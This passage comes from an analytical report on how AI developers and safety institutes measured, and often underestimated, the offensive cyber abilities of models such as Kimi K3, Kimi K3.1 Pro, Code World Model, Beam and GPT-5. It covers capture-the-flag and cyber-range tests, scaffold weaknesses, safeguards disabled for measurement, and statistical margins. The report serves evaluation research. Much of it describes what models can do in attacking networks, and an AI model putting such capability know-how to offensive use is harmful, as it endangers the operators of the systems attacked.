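The remaining evidence is three real flaws, some working exploits and Shou's claim that K3 did the work in the stated time. He has not shown how much guidance the agents received, how many false alarms they raised or what the search cost. Even if his whole account is true, it conflicts with the joint assessment less than it first appears to.

UK AISI and CAISI did not measure how well a model can read a large, real program and find a flaw that nobody has pointed out. That is a different task from exploiting a flaw. ExploitBench starts from a known flaw, and the range contains planted ones.

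A weaker model is also better suited to searching for vulnerabilities than to building a browser exploit. Thirty-two agents can each examine a different part of the code, and the search succeeds if any one of them finds a vulnerability. Most failures waste only computing time. In building a browser exploit, each stage depends on the one before, so an agent that is unreliable at any stage rarely finishes. Extra agents help only if they can continue from each other's progress.

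The targets are also very different. Browsers constantly run untrusted code, so Google has surrounded its JavaScript engine with defences meant to contain an attacker who has already exploited a flaw in it. Redis recommends running its servers only inside trusted networks, and one of Shou's exploits assumed a predictable memory layout. K3's score of zero out of 41 on the browser engine is therefore consistent with it having built an exploit for Redis.

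In *Calif MIE, Part I*, Suiche (2026) published an account of K3's attempt to take full control of a current Mac, another hardened target, through a known kind of flaw. After five days, K3 had made substantial progress but had not succeeded. An AI agent running on K3 wrote the account, so its details may be unreliable, but the outcome resembles K3's record on ExploitBench, where it never got more than part of the way.

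The Redis work weakens the interpretation in some coverage that K3 was poor at hacking in general. The institutes had not claimed that, although they encouraged it by plotting an "overall cyber capability" based on a single benchmark of browser exploits. The Redis work is consistent with their claim that K3 could attack weakly defended systems. It can't contradict the claim that K3 trailed the leading American models, because Shou did not run any of those models on the same search.

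### Moonshot's reduction of Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 24 October Moonshot introduced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and announced that it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights, which were due by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and from its reinforcement learning exercises, while trying to preserve the model's ordinary programming ability. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

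Moonshot compared the filtered model with a similar unfiltered version on an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws. The filtered model scored 81.0% and the unfiltered one 90.5%, so the filtering doubled the failure rate. The filtered model still did better than K3, which means the filtering slowed the growth of hacking ability between releases but did not reverse it.

One reason for the modest effect may be how Moonshot AI made the model. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a finished base model on particular kinds of work. Leaving hacking data out of that stage can't remove what K3 had already learned. The extra training also improved the model's general ability to work through long coding tasks, which is useful for hacking even if no one intends it to be.

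### The UK test in December

AISI tested K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones and found that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. AISI described it as the first open-weight model to reach that level. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same agent set-up and standard hacking tools, and that AISI disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot served it. K3.1 Pro refused nothing. One of the ranges imitates a small company that follows basic security guidance and runs antivirus software on every machine. A successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

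The test doesn't show that Moonshot's filtering failed, because AISI compared K3.1 Pro with another company's model, Mythos 5, and not with the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro. The unfiltered version might have beaten Mythos 5. Moonshot's own figures are the only direct evidence on the effect of the filtering, and they come from a test that outsiders have not seen.

The release even looks like a success by Moonshot's own standard, because K3.1 Pro did not extend the frontier. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published a week earlier, reports that those two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route to a successful attack. Neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed it.

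But that is a lenient standard for an open-weight model. AISI had to disable safeguards to measure what Mythos 5 and the OpenAI models could do, and the developers keep those safeguards on for the public. Users of K3.1 Pro don't have to disable any safeguards to get the abilities AISI measured. A model well below the frontier can still greatly increase what an attacker can do without supervision. K3.1 Pro probably did, since AISI had found no earlier open-weight model at that level.

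The December result also shows that the July assessment was a poor guide to what someone with enough computing power could make from K3's weights. In July, K3 finished a poorly defended range once in ten attempts. By late October, Moonshot had turned the same base model into one that could match June's best closed models on better-defended networks. K3 evidently had far more room to improve than gpt-oss. OpenAI gained almost nothing when it retrained that model for hacking, which had suggested that further training might add little. The December result doesn't make the July scores wrong for the model that Moonshot released that month, and few attackers have anything like Moonshot's resources.

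The same uncertainty now applies to K3.1 Pro. According to Faisal, AISI tested it through Moonshot's API, so the result describes the model as Moonshot serves it. It doesn't measure how much of the removed ability a well-funded group could restore by further training the published weights.

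## Code World Model and Beam: open-weight releases with admitted gaps in testing

Meta and the American company Reflection AI each released an open-weight model and published a report that acknowledged gaps in its hacking tests. Both companies said better tools might have raised their model's scores. Meta still judged the risk acceptable because other open models had done about as well. Reflection made a similar comparison and also argued that its model's results dropped too sharply on hard tasks for better tools to change the overall assessment.

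### Meta's tests of Code World Model

Code World Model (CWM) is a fairly small model, with 32 billion parameters, for writing and reasoning about code. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* is dated May 2026, but it compares CWM with three open models from 2025, so Meta probably ran the tests well before then.

Meta used three sets of practical tasks. The first, Cybench, consists of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from past contests. The second used ten machines from Hack The Box, a site for hacking practice, to test whether a model could take over a whole computer. The third was 12 private tasks in which the model had to exploit a flaw in a compiled program, usually to run its own code on a remote machine. Each model had ten 15-minute attempts at each task, and Meta counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

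| Test | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench tasks solved, of 40 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Hack The Box machines taken over, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hack The Box steps completed, average | 41.0% | 41.9% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Exploitation tasks solved, of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Meta made some effort to test the models fairly. It used the settings each model's developer recommends and tried several prompts. On the Hack The Box machines, it told the models what kinds of flaws were present, and when a model failed a step, it gave the model the answer and let it try the next step. CWM still completed only 41% of the steps.

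The models used a simple agent with two tools, Python and the Bash command line. Meta acknowledged that this "may underestimate capabilities" that a richer scaffold could bring out. A command line can run any program installed on the machine, so the limit of two tools probably mattered less than the agent's lack of support for planning and memory. On the exploitation tasks, Meta found that models guessed too much and used debugging tools too little. Tools like those in Google's Naptime, which had greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on similar work, might have helped.

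Meta also found that allowing more than 15 minutes produced almost no further successes. That is good evidence that lack of time wasn't limiting this agent, but a better agent might have used the extra time.

### From "no better than its peers" to "moderate"

Meta concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to increase cyber risk meaningfully, and rated the risk "moderate". Some premises of its argument are much better supported than others.

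Meta had to show that CWM is no better at hacking than models people can already download. The Hack The Box takeovers can't show this, because every model scored zero, and the models differed by only one success on the exploitation tasks. The comparison therefore depends mostly on Cybench. Ten successes in 40 tasks could reflect a true success rate on similar tasks of anywhere from about 14% to 40%, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference between CWM and its peers. Still, none of the three sets of tasks suggests that CWM was better than all of them.

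Meta also had to assume that its weak scaffold did not hold CWM back more than the other models. It noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting a task, which may explain why that model solved none of the hard Cybench tasks. This kind of error strengthens Meta's conclusion, because if gpt-oss-120b is more capable than its score indicates, CWM adds even less to what attackers already have. Comparison with other underelicited models can therefore still support a claim about marginal risk, and one available model that is at least as capable as the new one is enough. The comparison misleads only if the testers underestimated the new model more than the best alternative.

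Further training could produce that error, and Meta did not test for it. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not retrain CWM for misuse, although OpenAI had done this with gpt-oss. This is a poor assumption for an open-weight model, because one expert can retrain the model and publish the result for everyone else. But the same expert could retrain Qwen3-Coder instead. Skipping this test undermines Meta's conclusion only if CWM would gain more from retraining than its rivals would, and Meta had no evidence on whether it would.

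Rating CWM's risk as "moderate" because it is "no better than its peers" also assumes that the peers pose only moderate risk. Meta's framework describes two severe outcomes in absolute terms: an automated attack on a well-protected corporate network, and the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them. If gpt-oss-120b can already cause either outcome, CWM could be no better and still pose more than moderate risk. OpenAI's worst-case study gives some support for the view that gpt-oss-120b falls below that level, though the study barely covered searching real code.

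Meta's rating was probably still right, though the model's low scores support it better than the comparison does. The model failed all ten attempts at 11 of 12 small exploitation tasks, so it was far from being able to reliably attack hardened software.

Meta later gave the same rating to a model without reporting any cyber test. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a repost of Meta's model card for an open-weight model from August 2026, lists the cyber risk as "Moderate or lower risk (inferred)". Meta inferred this because Muse Glimmer was broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had the same rating. The inference is reasonable but could be wrong, because a generally weaker model can be better at hacking, as gpt-5-thinking-mini was on OpenAI's cyber range.

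In October Meta released the weights of a far larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model met the company's thresholds for release and refers readers to its model card for detailed results. Meta promised a full evaluation report "soon", so outsiders could download the model before they could read that report.

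### Reflection's tests of Beam

Reflection released the weights of Beam, its first open model, a day later, on 16 October 2026 (Marshall 2026: *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). Beam has 501 billion parameters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team 2026), which sets out the company's case on cyber risk, is dated November.

Reflection tested Beam on 50 private capture-the-flag tasks from Irregular. Forty test single skills, and ten come from CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. The model could issue up to 1,000 commands per task.

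| Difficulty | Number of tasks | Beam | All models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 solved | Most solved all or nearly all |
| Medium | 21 | About half solved | Roughly half to two-thirds solved |
| Hard | 14 | Second-highest number solved | Between one and six solved |
| Expert | 1 | Not solved | One model solved it |

Reflection rated Beam's cyber risk "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

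Reflection describes Beam as reliable on routine work, but it solved only nine of the 14 easy tasks (64%), while most of the other models solved nearly all of them, apparently in the same scaffold. Beam ranked second on hard tasks, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain the five easy ones it missed.

Refusals are one possible cause. In Reflection's separate test of harmful requests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of those about cyberattacks, compared with 67.0% for Kimi K3, but the cyber assessment gives no refusal rate for the Irregular tasks. Beam may also stop too early, because Reflection penalised it during training for using unnecessary tokens. Ioannis Antonoglou, Reflection's chief technology officer, told Marshall that a model trained naively this way "will just learn to not solve the task", but that a very large amount of training had prevented this. Either cause would make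 Beam's score understate its ability.

### The argument from a drop on hard tasks

Reflection ran the tests in Mirror, its general-purpose scaffold, which it had not tuned for security work. It acknowledged that a stronger scaffold could raise Beam's score "materially". But it argued that this limitation did not change its assessment, because Beam performed much worse on hard tasks than on medium ones and was far from able to carry out a whole attack alone.

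A drop in a model's success rate on harder tasks shows where its ability ends only if the difficulty labels rank tasks for models roughly as they do for people. Irregular's labels did so across all the models Reflection tested, although the easy tasks Beam missed fit this ranking less well. The labels on Cybench worked poorly in Meta's tests, where CWM and two of the other three models solved a larger share of the hard tasks than of the medium ones. Each solved only one of the eight hard tasks, so this is weak evidence, but it shows that the labels can mislead.

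Even with good labels, a task can be hard either because it requires a skill the model lacks or because it is long. If a task has n steps and the model has the same independent chance s of completing each one, its chance of finishing is

p = s^n

A small change in s then has a large effect on long tasks:

| Chance of completing each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
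| 97% | 91% | 74% | 54% |

A model that completes 90% of steps looks competent on short tasks but almost incapable of long ones. If a scaffold that checks results and retries failed steps raised that rate to 97%, most of the gap between short and long tasks would disappear. A better scaffold can therefore help most on long tasks, provided the model can do every step at least some of the time. Reflection, however, thought its scaffold was unlikely to explain the failures on CyScenarioBench because those tasks are long and complex.

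If the model has no chance of completing one of the steps, retrying won't help, and the drop reflects a real limit on its ability. We can't tell from the drop alone which explanation is right. TechInformed points out that the later steps of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company, require both longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

Testers can separate the two explanations by supplying the answer to a failed step, as Meta did, and seeing whether the model completes the rest. They can also run the same tasks in a second, stronger scaffold. If scores on medium tasks rise while scores on hard ones stay flat, a ceiling becomes much more likely. Reading the transcripts also helps, as it did in one of Reflection's biology tests, where Reflection traced Beam's uneven results mainly to inconsistent choices of strategy. Beam averaged 27.9% on that test but 51.6% when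 Reflection counted the best of three attempts, which moved it from eleventh place to fifth. The cyber assessment includes none of these checks.

### Other evidence on Beam

The best support for Reflection's conclusion comes from a separate pre-release evaluation by Irregular. Beam's average success rate on single-skill tasks ranged from 43% to 60% by category, but it completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. Irregular judged that Beam could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks and did not materially change the threat "in its tested form". But a model that scores zero on the scenarios may still be close to succeeding. GPT-5.3-Codex also scored zero, a month before GPT-5.4 Thinking completed five.

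The words "in its tested form" matter because anyone can modify Beam. Reflection recommends it as a base for fine-tuning, but the company's cyber assessment covers no version retrained for hacking. Reflection tried to keep exploits and malware out of the training data, but someone with the weights could train the model on such material. Reflection also reported that Beam's abilities kept improving as the company increased the computing power for reinforcement learning, "with no sign of a plateau". That result comes from general tests, and the training used far more computing power than most attackers have, but it is a reason to doubt that Beam's hacking scores are near their limit.

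Reflection also called strong results on such tasks "necessary but not sufficient evidence" that a model would help real attackers. However, o3's discovery of the Linux flaw had shown that such results are not strictly necessary.

The comparison with other open models is a stronger argument for the "Limited" rating, because Beam did not match the best of them. But the rating is relative, so a model can be quite dangerous and still receive it. Kimi K3's weights were already public, and UK AISI and CAISI had judged K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended companies. A new model with the same ability could still be rated "Limited" because it would add little to what K3 already offers. As open models improve, more capable models can receive the same rating.

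### A qualified estimate or no estimate

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, a predecessor of K3, without a safety evaluation, and independent researchers assessed it afterwards. Outside assessment can be quick. CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, for hacking and other abilities in November 2025, the month it was released. It found K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, though behind the leading American ones. But an assessment made after release comes too late to stop the weights from being released.

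The reports on CWM and Beam were more useful to the public than no reports would have been. Because Meta disclosed its two-tool agent and gpt-oss-120b's half-refusals, readers can see the probable direction of the errors. Reflection's breakdown by difficulty shows Beam's odd result on easy tasks, which a single total would have hidden. When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders may need weeks of work and expensive hardware to produce their own results.

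When a developer says nothing about a model's hacking risk, readers at least cannot mistake that for reassurance. Muse Glimmer's rating shows how a label such as "moderate" can be carried over from one model to another without a reported test. Neither Meta nor Reflection estimated how many points its model had lost because of a weak scaffold. Both could have made a first estimate by rerunning the failed tasks in a scaffold built for security work while they could still withhold the weights.

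## What the cases share and where they differ

The table lists eleven public claims from the cases. GPT-5 has two rows because later evidence affected OpenAI's two claims about it differently.

| Claim | Kind | Set-up tested | Later evidence | Same claim? | Decision changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 doesn't improve on existing exploitation tools (2023) | Marginal | Outside experts, tools undisclosed | A newer GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 published flaws | Partly | None known |
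| Language models aren't likely to disrupt exploitation (Meta, April 2024) | Absolute | One reply, no tools | GPT-4 Turbo's score on one of Meta's tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00 | Same tests, narrower claim | None known |
| No meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Marginal | No tools in exploitation tests; study of 62 employees | None known for this model | – | None known |
| GPT-5 is below High (August 2025) | Absolute | Command line, 16 to 30 attempts | XBOW's agent hacked nearly twice as many live targets with it | No | None linked to XBOW |
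| GPT-5 doesn't enable the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Absolute | 50 turns per challenge | 22 zero-days in open-source software; OpenAI's own security agent | Yes, for discovery | None known |
| gpt-oss is below High even after retraining (August 2025) | Absolute | Exercises and a small range | Both models recognised a FreeBSD flaw in selected code | No | None known |
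| GPT-5.5 is as good as Mythos Preview (commentators, spring 2026) | Comparative | Early version of Mythos Preview | The partners' version beat GPT-5.5 by 18 full exploits to none | Yes, for exploits | None known |
| Open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months (July 2026) | Comparative | Equal token budgets, no model-specific elicitation | Other estimates of six to eight months; AISI found the gap "broadly held" | Yes | None known |
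| Kimi K3 is well behind leading US models (July 2026) | Comparative | One benchmark, one range | Working exploits for Redis | No | None known |
| Code World Model adds little risk | Marginal | Simple agent with two tools | None known | – | None known |
| Beam adds little risk (2026) | Marginal | General scaffold, not tuned for security | None known since release | – | None known |

### Contradictions and different abilities

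Later evidence clearly contradicted two of the eleven claims. GPT-5 did help people find flaws that matter in practice, and the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners used was better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

Two other claims are in doubt. Google's researchers showed that Meta's scores from April 2024 were far too low, but also thought models were not yet ready to change real security work much. The study of GPT-4 used a newer version of the model, and that version may have found ready-made exploits online.

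In three cases, the later evidence concerned a different ability from the one the original tests mainly measured. XBOW showed that GPT-5 was good at attacking web applications when run inside XBOW's own system, which doesn't show whether GPT-5 meets OpenAI's High threshold. Outsiders reported using gpt-oss and Kimi K3 to find flaws in real code, which the original tests had hardly covered.

AISI's estimate of the lag has remained roughly accurate. Nobody appears to have retested Llama 3.1, Code World Model or Beam with better tools, so the other three claims are still unresolved.

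The original tests often didn't measure how well models find flaws, partly because this is hard to score. Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that no benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the leading models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* comes closest to testing K3 on the kind of work it did on Redis. In one of its three sets of tests, open-ended research on real targets, K3 made progress but produced no verified result. K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen complete a multi-stage scenario in CyScenarioBench, but the strongest closed models were still clearly ahead. Irregular's targets may be harder than Redis, but its results still support the two institutes' conclusions about K3.

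There is no public sign that any of the later evidence changed a release decision. OpenAI began treating its models as High in 2026, but it cited its own benchmark scores. The clearest practical response came from Redis, which sped up fixes for two of the three documented flaws, according to Means. Timing partly explains the lack of visible effect on releases. In OpenAI's report on GPT-5, METR noted that if it had found serious risks from the model's autonomy, the best time to act would already have passed by the time it got access. A model can pose risks before release because its developer uses it internally and thieves could steal it.

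### Where the errors came from

The causes fall into six groups.

| Cause | Clearest evidence | Where else it may matter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak scaffold | Meta's tests without tools | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Beam, AISI's lag estimate |
| Too few attempts | o3 found a known Linux flaw in one of 100 runs on a large input | GPT-5 on OpenAI's range |
| Small token or turn budget | GPT-5.3-Codex handled tasks three times as long with 10 million tokens | GPT-5 with 50 turns, K3 on The Last Ones |
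| Wrong version | Early Mythos Preview | GPT-4 |
| Test too easy | AISI's narrow tasks for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | CyberGym |
| Test too narrow | Exercises used to estimate the worst case for gpt-oss | K3's "overall" ability from one benchmark |

Testers can reduce the first three errors by rerunning the same test with more effort, but that doesn't help if they have the wrong version of the model or a test of the wrong ability.

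Several errors can affect one comparison. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on AISI's second-hardest group of tasks, according to The Decoder, so those tasks could no longer distinguish it from a better model. On the hardest group, it scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Higher scores were still possible on that group, but the comparison had another source of error because AISI had tested the early version of Mythos Preview.

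A test can also be too hard. According to Irregular, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, so the test couldn't rank them. Some tasks may be impossible. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that they estimated only 60–70% of its 898 flaws allow an attacker to run arbitrary code. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, which is 17% of the whole set but about 27% of the tasks Epoch AI treats as achievable.

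Small losses in measured ability can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate this in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic papers that test AI, using nine features of a test, such as its tools and prompts. If each feature preserves 95% of a model's ability, the test captures 0.95⁹, or 63%, of it. At 90% each, the test captures 39%. They acknowledge that the features don't act independently. In Google's results on Meta's memory-corruption tests, for example, repeated attempts helped GPT-4 Turbo much more once it had proper tools.

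Some failures reflect real limits on a model's ability rather than poor elicitation. METR classified GPT-5's failures on its software tasks and identified at least seven tasks that the model never solved and that METR was confident were beyond its ability. None of the low cyber estimates came with a comparable count.

### From the report to the headline

Qualifications can disappear before a journalist sees the report. OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives the model an average success rate of 35% on Pattern Labs' challenges in finding and exploiting flaws. Two paragraphs later, it states without qualification that GPT-5 does not enable the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. Irregular, as Pattern Labs is now called, wrote more cautiously in its own article that the model "still falls short of being a dependable offensive security tool", which leaves open the possibility that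 it can find some flaws.

OpenAI made two statements about elicitation in the same report that leave very different impressions. It warned that better scaffolding could substantially raise GPT-5's scores on hacking exercises. But for METR's tests of autonomy, it said it knew of no elicitation techniques or internal tools that would drastically improve performance. The statements are compatible, since the first is about what might happen and the second is about what OpenAI knew. Still, a reader who sees only the second would be much more confident in the scores.

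News coverage can then make a narrow result sound general. The subheading of Shen's article gave Kimi K3 an "overall score of 32.2 per cent", but that was its score on ExploitBench, one of the two tests in the preliminary assessment by UK AISI and CAISI.

High estimates also lose their qualifications. XBOW's announcement had "hidden hacking power" in its title, but de Moor and Ziegler wrote in the text that GPT-5 "performs as expected in isolation". The Stack attributed the claim of 19 Redis zero-days to the researchers and reported that Redis had not yet responded. Redis responded on 27 July that it could find public documentation for only three.

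Corrections may also be easy to miss. AISI mentioned the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview in a post about how fast AI hacking ability was advancing, without explaining that Anthropic's partners had been using that checkpoint since launch.

Headlines are only indirect evidence of what the public believes, and nobody has surveyed readers about these cases. There is better evidence of how researchers describe their own results.

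### The Frontier Lag audit

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for work on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. They found 112,303 records and kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on a practical task. Their audit focuses on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and does not cover cybersecurity.

Gringras and Salahshoor used Epoch AI's general index of ability to compare the best model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about four points a year.

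An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. The full papers often left out the missing details too. Of those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether it was switched on.

The size of the lag is less certain than the wording problem. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave a test date, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report their dates may be more careful in other ways, so this smaller figure may not hold for the whole field. The 52.5% figure doesn't depend on dates, but it relies on a language model's reading of the abstracts, which Gringras and Salahshoor corrected using a sample of 231 papers that people had also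 classified.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any experiments, so they don't know how many conclusions would change with a better model. They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models than papers with positive ones, but could not confirm that they had. The audit is therefore good evidence that researchers generalise from one set-up to AI as a whole, but not good evidence that they do so mainly when AI performs badly.

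Developers' cyber reports differ in that most cover one new, named model. Meta's April 2024 conclusion most closely matches the problem in the audit, because it was about language models in general and came from tests in which models had no tools.

### Ability and risk

A low estimate of risk can be right even when a low test score understates a model's hacking ability. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that risk also depends on how often attackers would use an ability and how much harm they would do with it.

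Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example is phishing. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. Another organisation's count fell suddenly that year, which the organisation attributed to the closure of a free web domain provider. If attackers lacked domains rather than well-written emails, better emails would make little difference. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that attackers may simply have been slow to adopt the models.

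Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) developed a similar idea at Google DeepMind in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They drew seven typical attack sequences from records of over 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then looked for the bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from attackers. On this view, a model is dangerous mainly if it makes one of those stages much quicker or easier.

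Some low estimates have a good defence. GPT-4 Turbo's perfect score on 100-line programs did not remove any obvious bottleneck for a real attacker, and several of the Redis exploits worked only for someone who already had access to the server.

But the defence works only for claims about risk. OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 does not enable a certain kind of work is about ability, and attackers' motives do not affect whether it is true. OpenAI also defines its High threshold by what a model can do.

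A developer who assumes that attackers face other difficulties also needs evidence that they do. Wallace and colleagues expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced attackers who use AI to remove bottlenecks and scale up their operations. They then tested gpt-oss on exercises and a small cyber range. Those tests can't show which bottlenecks a real group faces or whether the model would remove them.

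Considering more than ability can also raise the estimate of risk. Rodriguez and colleagues found that testers concentrate on exploitation and often overlook other stages of an attack where AI could help considerably, such as avoiding detection and keeping access to a hacked system. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt AI when it cuts their costs or lets them attack many targets at once. Open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI estimated to be far cheaper to run than comparable closed ones, may do both. The phishing figures date from when models were much less capable and far worse at working alone, so they are weak evidence about how attackers will use models like V4-Pro.

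### Why the cases can't give an error rate

Two of the eleven claims were contradicted, but 18% is not a reliable measure of how often cyber estimates are wrong, because many of these cases attracted attention when someone announced that a model was better at hacking than its developer or a government had reported. Some of those people had a product to sell. A security company that repeated a developer's test and got the same result would have little reason to publicise it.

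Some confirmations get published, such as Irregular's tests of K3 and AISI's later estimate of the lag, but both organisations test models as part of their regular work. Nobody knows how many other estimates further testing would confirm.

The selection can also hide errors, because a low estimate goes unchallenged if nobody retests the model, and outsiders have the most reason to retest new or famous models. The true error rate could therefore be higher or lower than these cases suggest.

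To measure how often published assessments underestimate hacking ability, researchers would have to draw a random sample of them, choose a stronger set-up in advance, rerun every test and publish all the results. Gringras and Salahshoor registered their plan in advance and searched systematically, but they audited papers and did not rerun tests. Anyone with enough computing power could rerun tests of open-weight models years later. Researchers could rerun tests of a closed model only while its developer still offered the version originally tested.

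## How large a safety margin the errors imply

Nobody has measured what share of past estimates proved too low, so a developer can't use that share to set a safety margin. But it can estimate how much a particular score might understate a model's ability. The test runs may have had bad luck, the testers may have used a weak set-up, or people may later learn to get more out of the model. Each possibility needs its own margin, because extra test runs correct only for bad luck and a stronger scaffold corrects only for a weak set-up.

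### The margin for chance

Suppose a model has the same probability p of succeeding on every attempt, and no attempt affects another. The chance that it fails all n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were any higher, n failures in a row would be less than 5% likely.

| Result | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
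|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% |
| 0 of 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 of 41 | 7% |
| 0 of 299 | 1% |

UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 scored zero out of 41 on browser exploits, a result that is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to 7%. GPT-5's 30 failures in 30 attempts at a cyber range scenario are compatible with a rate of up to 9.5%. When there is at least one success, the standard exact method gives both a lower and an upper limit. For example, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a rate of roughly 0.3% to 45%.

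These bounds are for a single attempt, but attackers can usually try again. If an attacker makes k attempts, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

After 30 failed test runs, an attacker with ten attempts could have a chance of success as high as 63%. If the attacker makes as many attempts as the testers did, that chance could reach 95%, however many runs the testers made. To show that ten attempts give an attacker at most a 10% chance, testers would need 285 failures and no successes, far more runs than any of the cyber ranges had.

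The assumption of independent, similar trials is often wrong. K3's 41 failures came from 41 different flaws, so the 7% describes its average success rate on flaws of that kind, and it could be much better at one of them. Repeated runs on a single task may not be independent, because the model may fail each time for the same reason. The formula that Wallace and colleagues used for gpt-oss allows for this by replacing n with n^α. If α were 0.5 (an invented value), 30 failures would count as only about five and a half independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 9.5% to 42%.

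More runs can't correct for a poor set-up. A model that needs a debugger and doesn't have one might fail all 1,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its success rate. That bound is accurate for the model without a debugger, but it is almost no use for estimating how often the model would succeed with one.

### The margin for elicitation

Percentage points are a poor unit for this error. A rise from 1% to 11% is a large change in ability, while a rise from 50% to 60% is a modest one. It is better to compare odds, p/(1 − p), and to measure the effect of a stronger set-up by how much it multiplies them:

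R = [p_after / (1 − p_after)] ÷ [p_before / (1 − p_before)]

The top memory-corruption score in Google's Naptime tests rose from 0.24 to 0.76, so the odds rose tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.17. On CAISI's scale, multiplying the odds by R adds 400 × log₁₀(R) points, so a tenfold increase equals 400 points.

The same calculation for several earlier results gives a wide spread:

| Change in set-up | Before | After | Odds multiplied by | Points on CAISI's scale |
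|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, top score before and after Naptime | 0.24 | 0.76 | 10 | 400 |
| Same test, GPT-4 Turbo only, unintended shortcut removed | 0.12 | 0.55 | 9 | 380 |
| GPT-5 on known flaws, minimal to high reasoning effort | 7.7% | 22.0% | 3.4 | 210 |
| GLM-5.1 on known flaws, ordinary coding agent to Tencent's system | 68.7% | 84.0% | 2.4 | 150 |
| GPT-5 on web tasks, ordinary coding agent to specialised one | 67.3% | 76.9% | 1.6 | 80 |

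The conversions are approximate, because CAISI's scale is based on individual tasks, while these figures are averages, and Google's include partial credit.

The rise from 0.05 to 1.00 on Meta's buffer overflow tests can't be converted to a change in odds, because a score of 1.00 has no failures to divide by and its odds are therefore infinite. It shows that the model's ability exceeded what the test could measure, but not by how much. When the starting score is close to zero, a difference of 0.03 can more than double the apparent effect. A single try with Naptime scored 0.71 on those tests, which multiplies the odds by about 47 compared with Meta's published 0.05, but by 120 compared with the 0.02 that Google got when it reran Meta's prompt.

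To correct a measured success rate p for a weak set-up, a developer can apply the multiplier in reverse:

corrected p = R × p / (1 − p + R × p)

With R = 10, a measured 1% becomes 9%, 10% becomes 53% and 50% becomes 91%. Zero stays zero, so a developer whose model never succeeded should start from the upper bound that allows for chance. For K3's browser exploits, that bound is 7%, which becomes 43%. Even this harsh correction, applied only to K3, leaves it slightly behind the leading American models, which succeeded on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, or 49%. But the correction greatly changes the basis for claims about K3's absolute ability, from zero to 43%.

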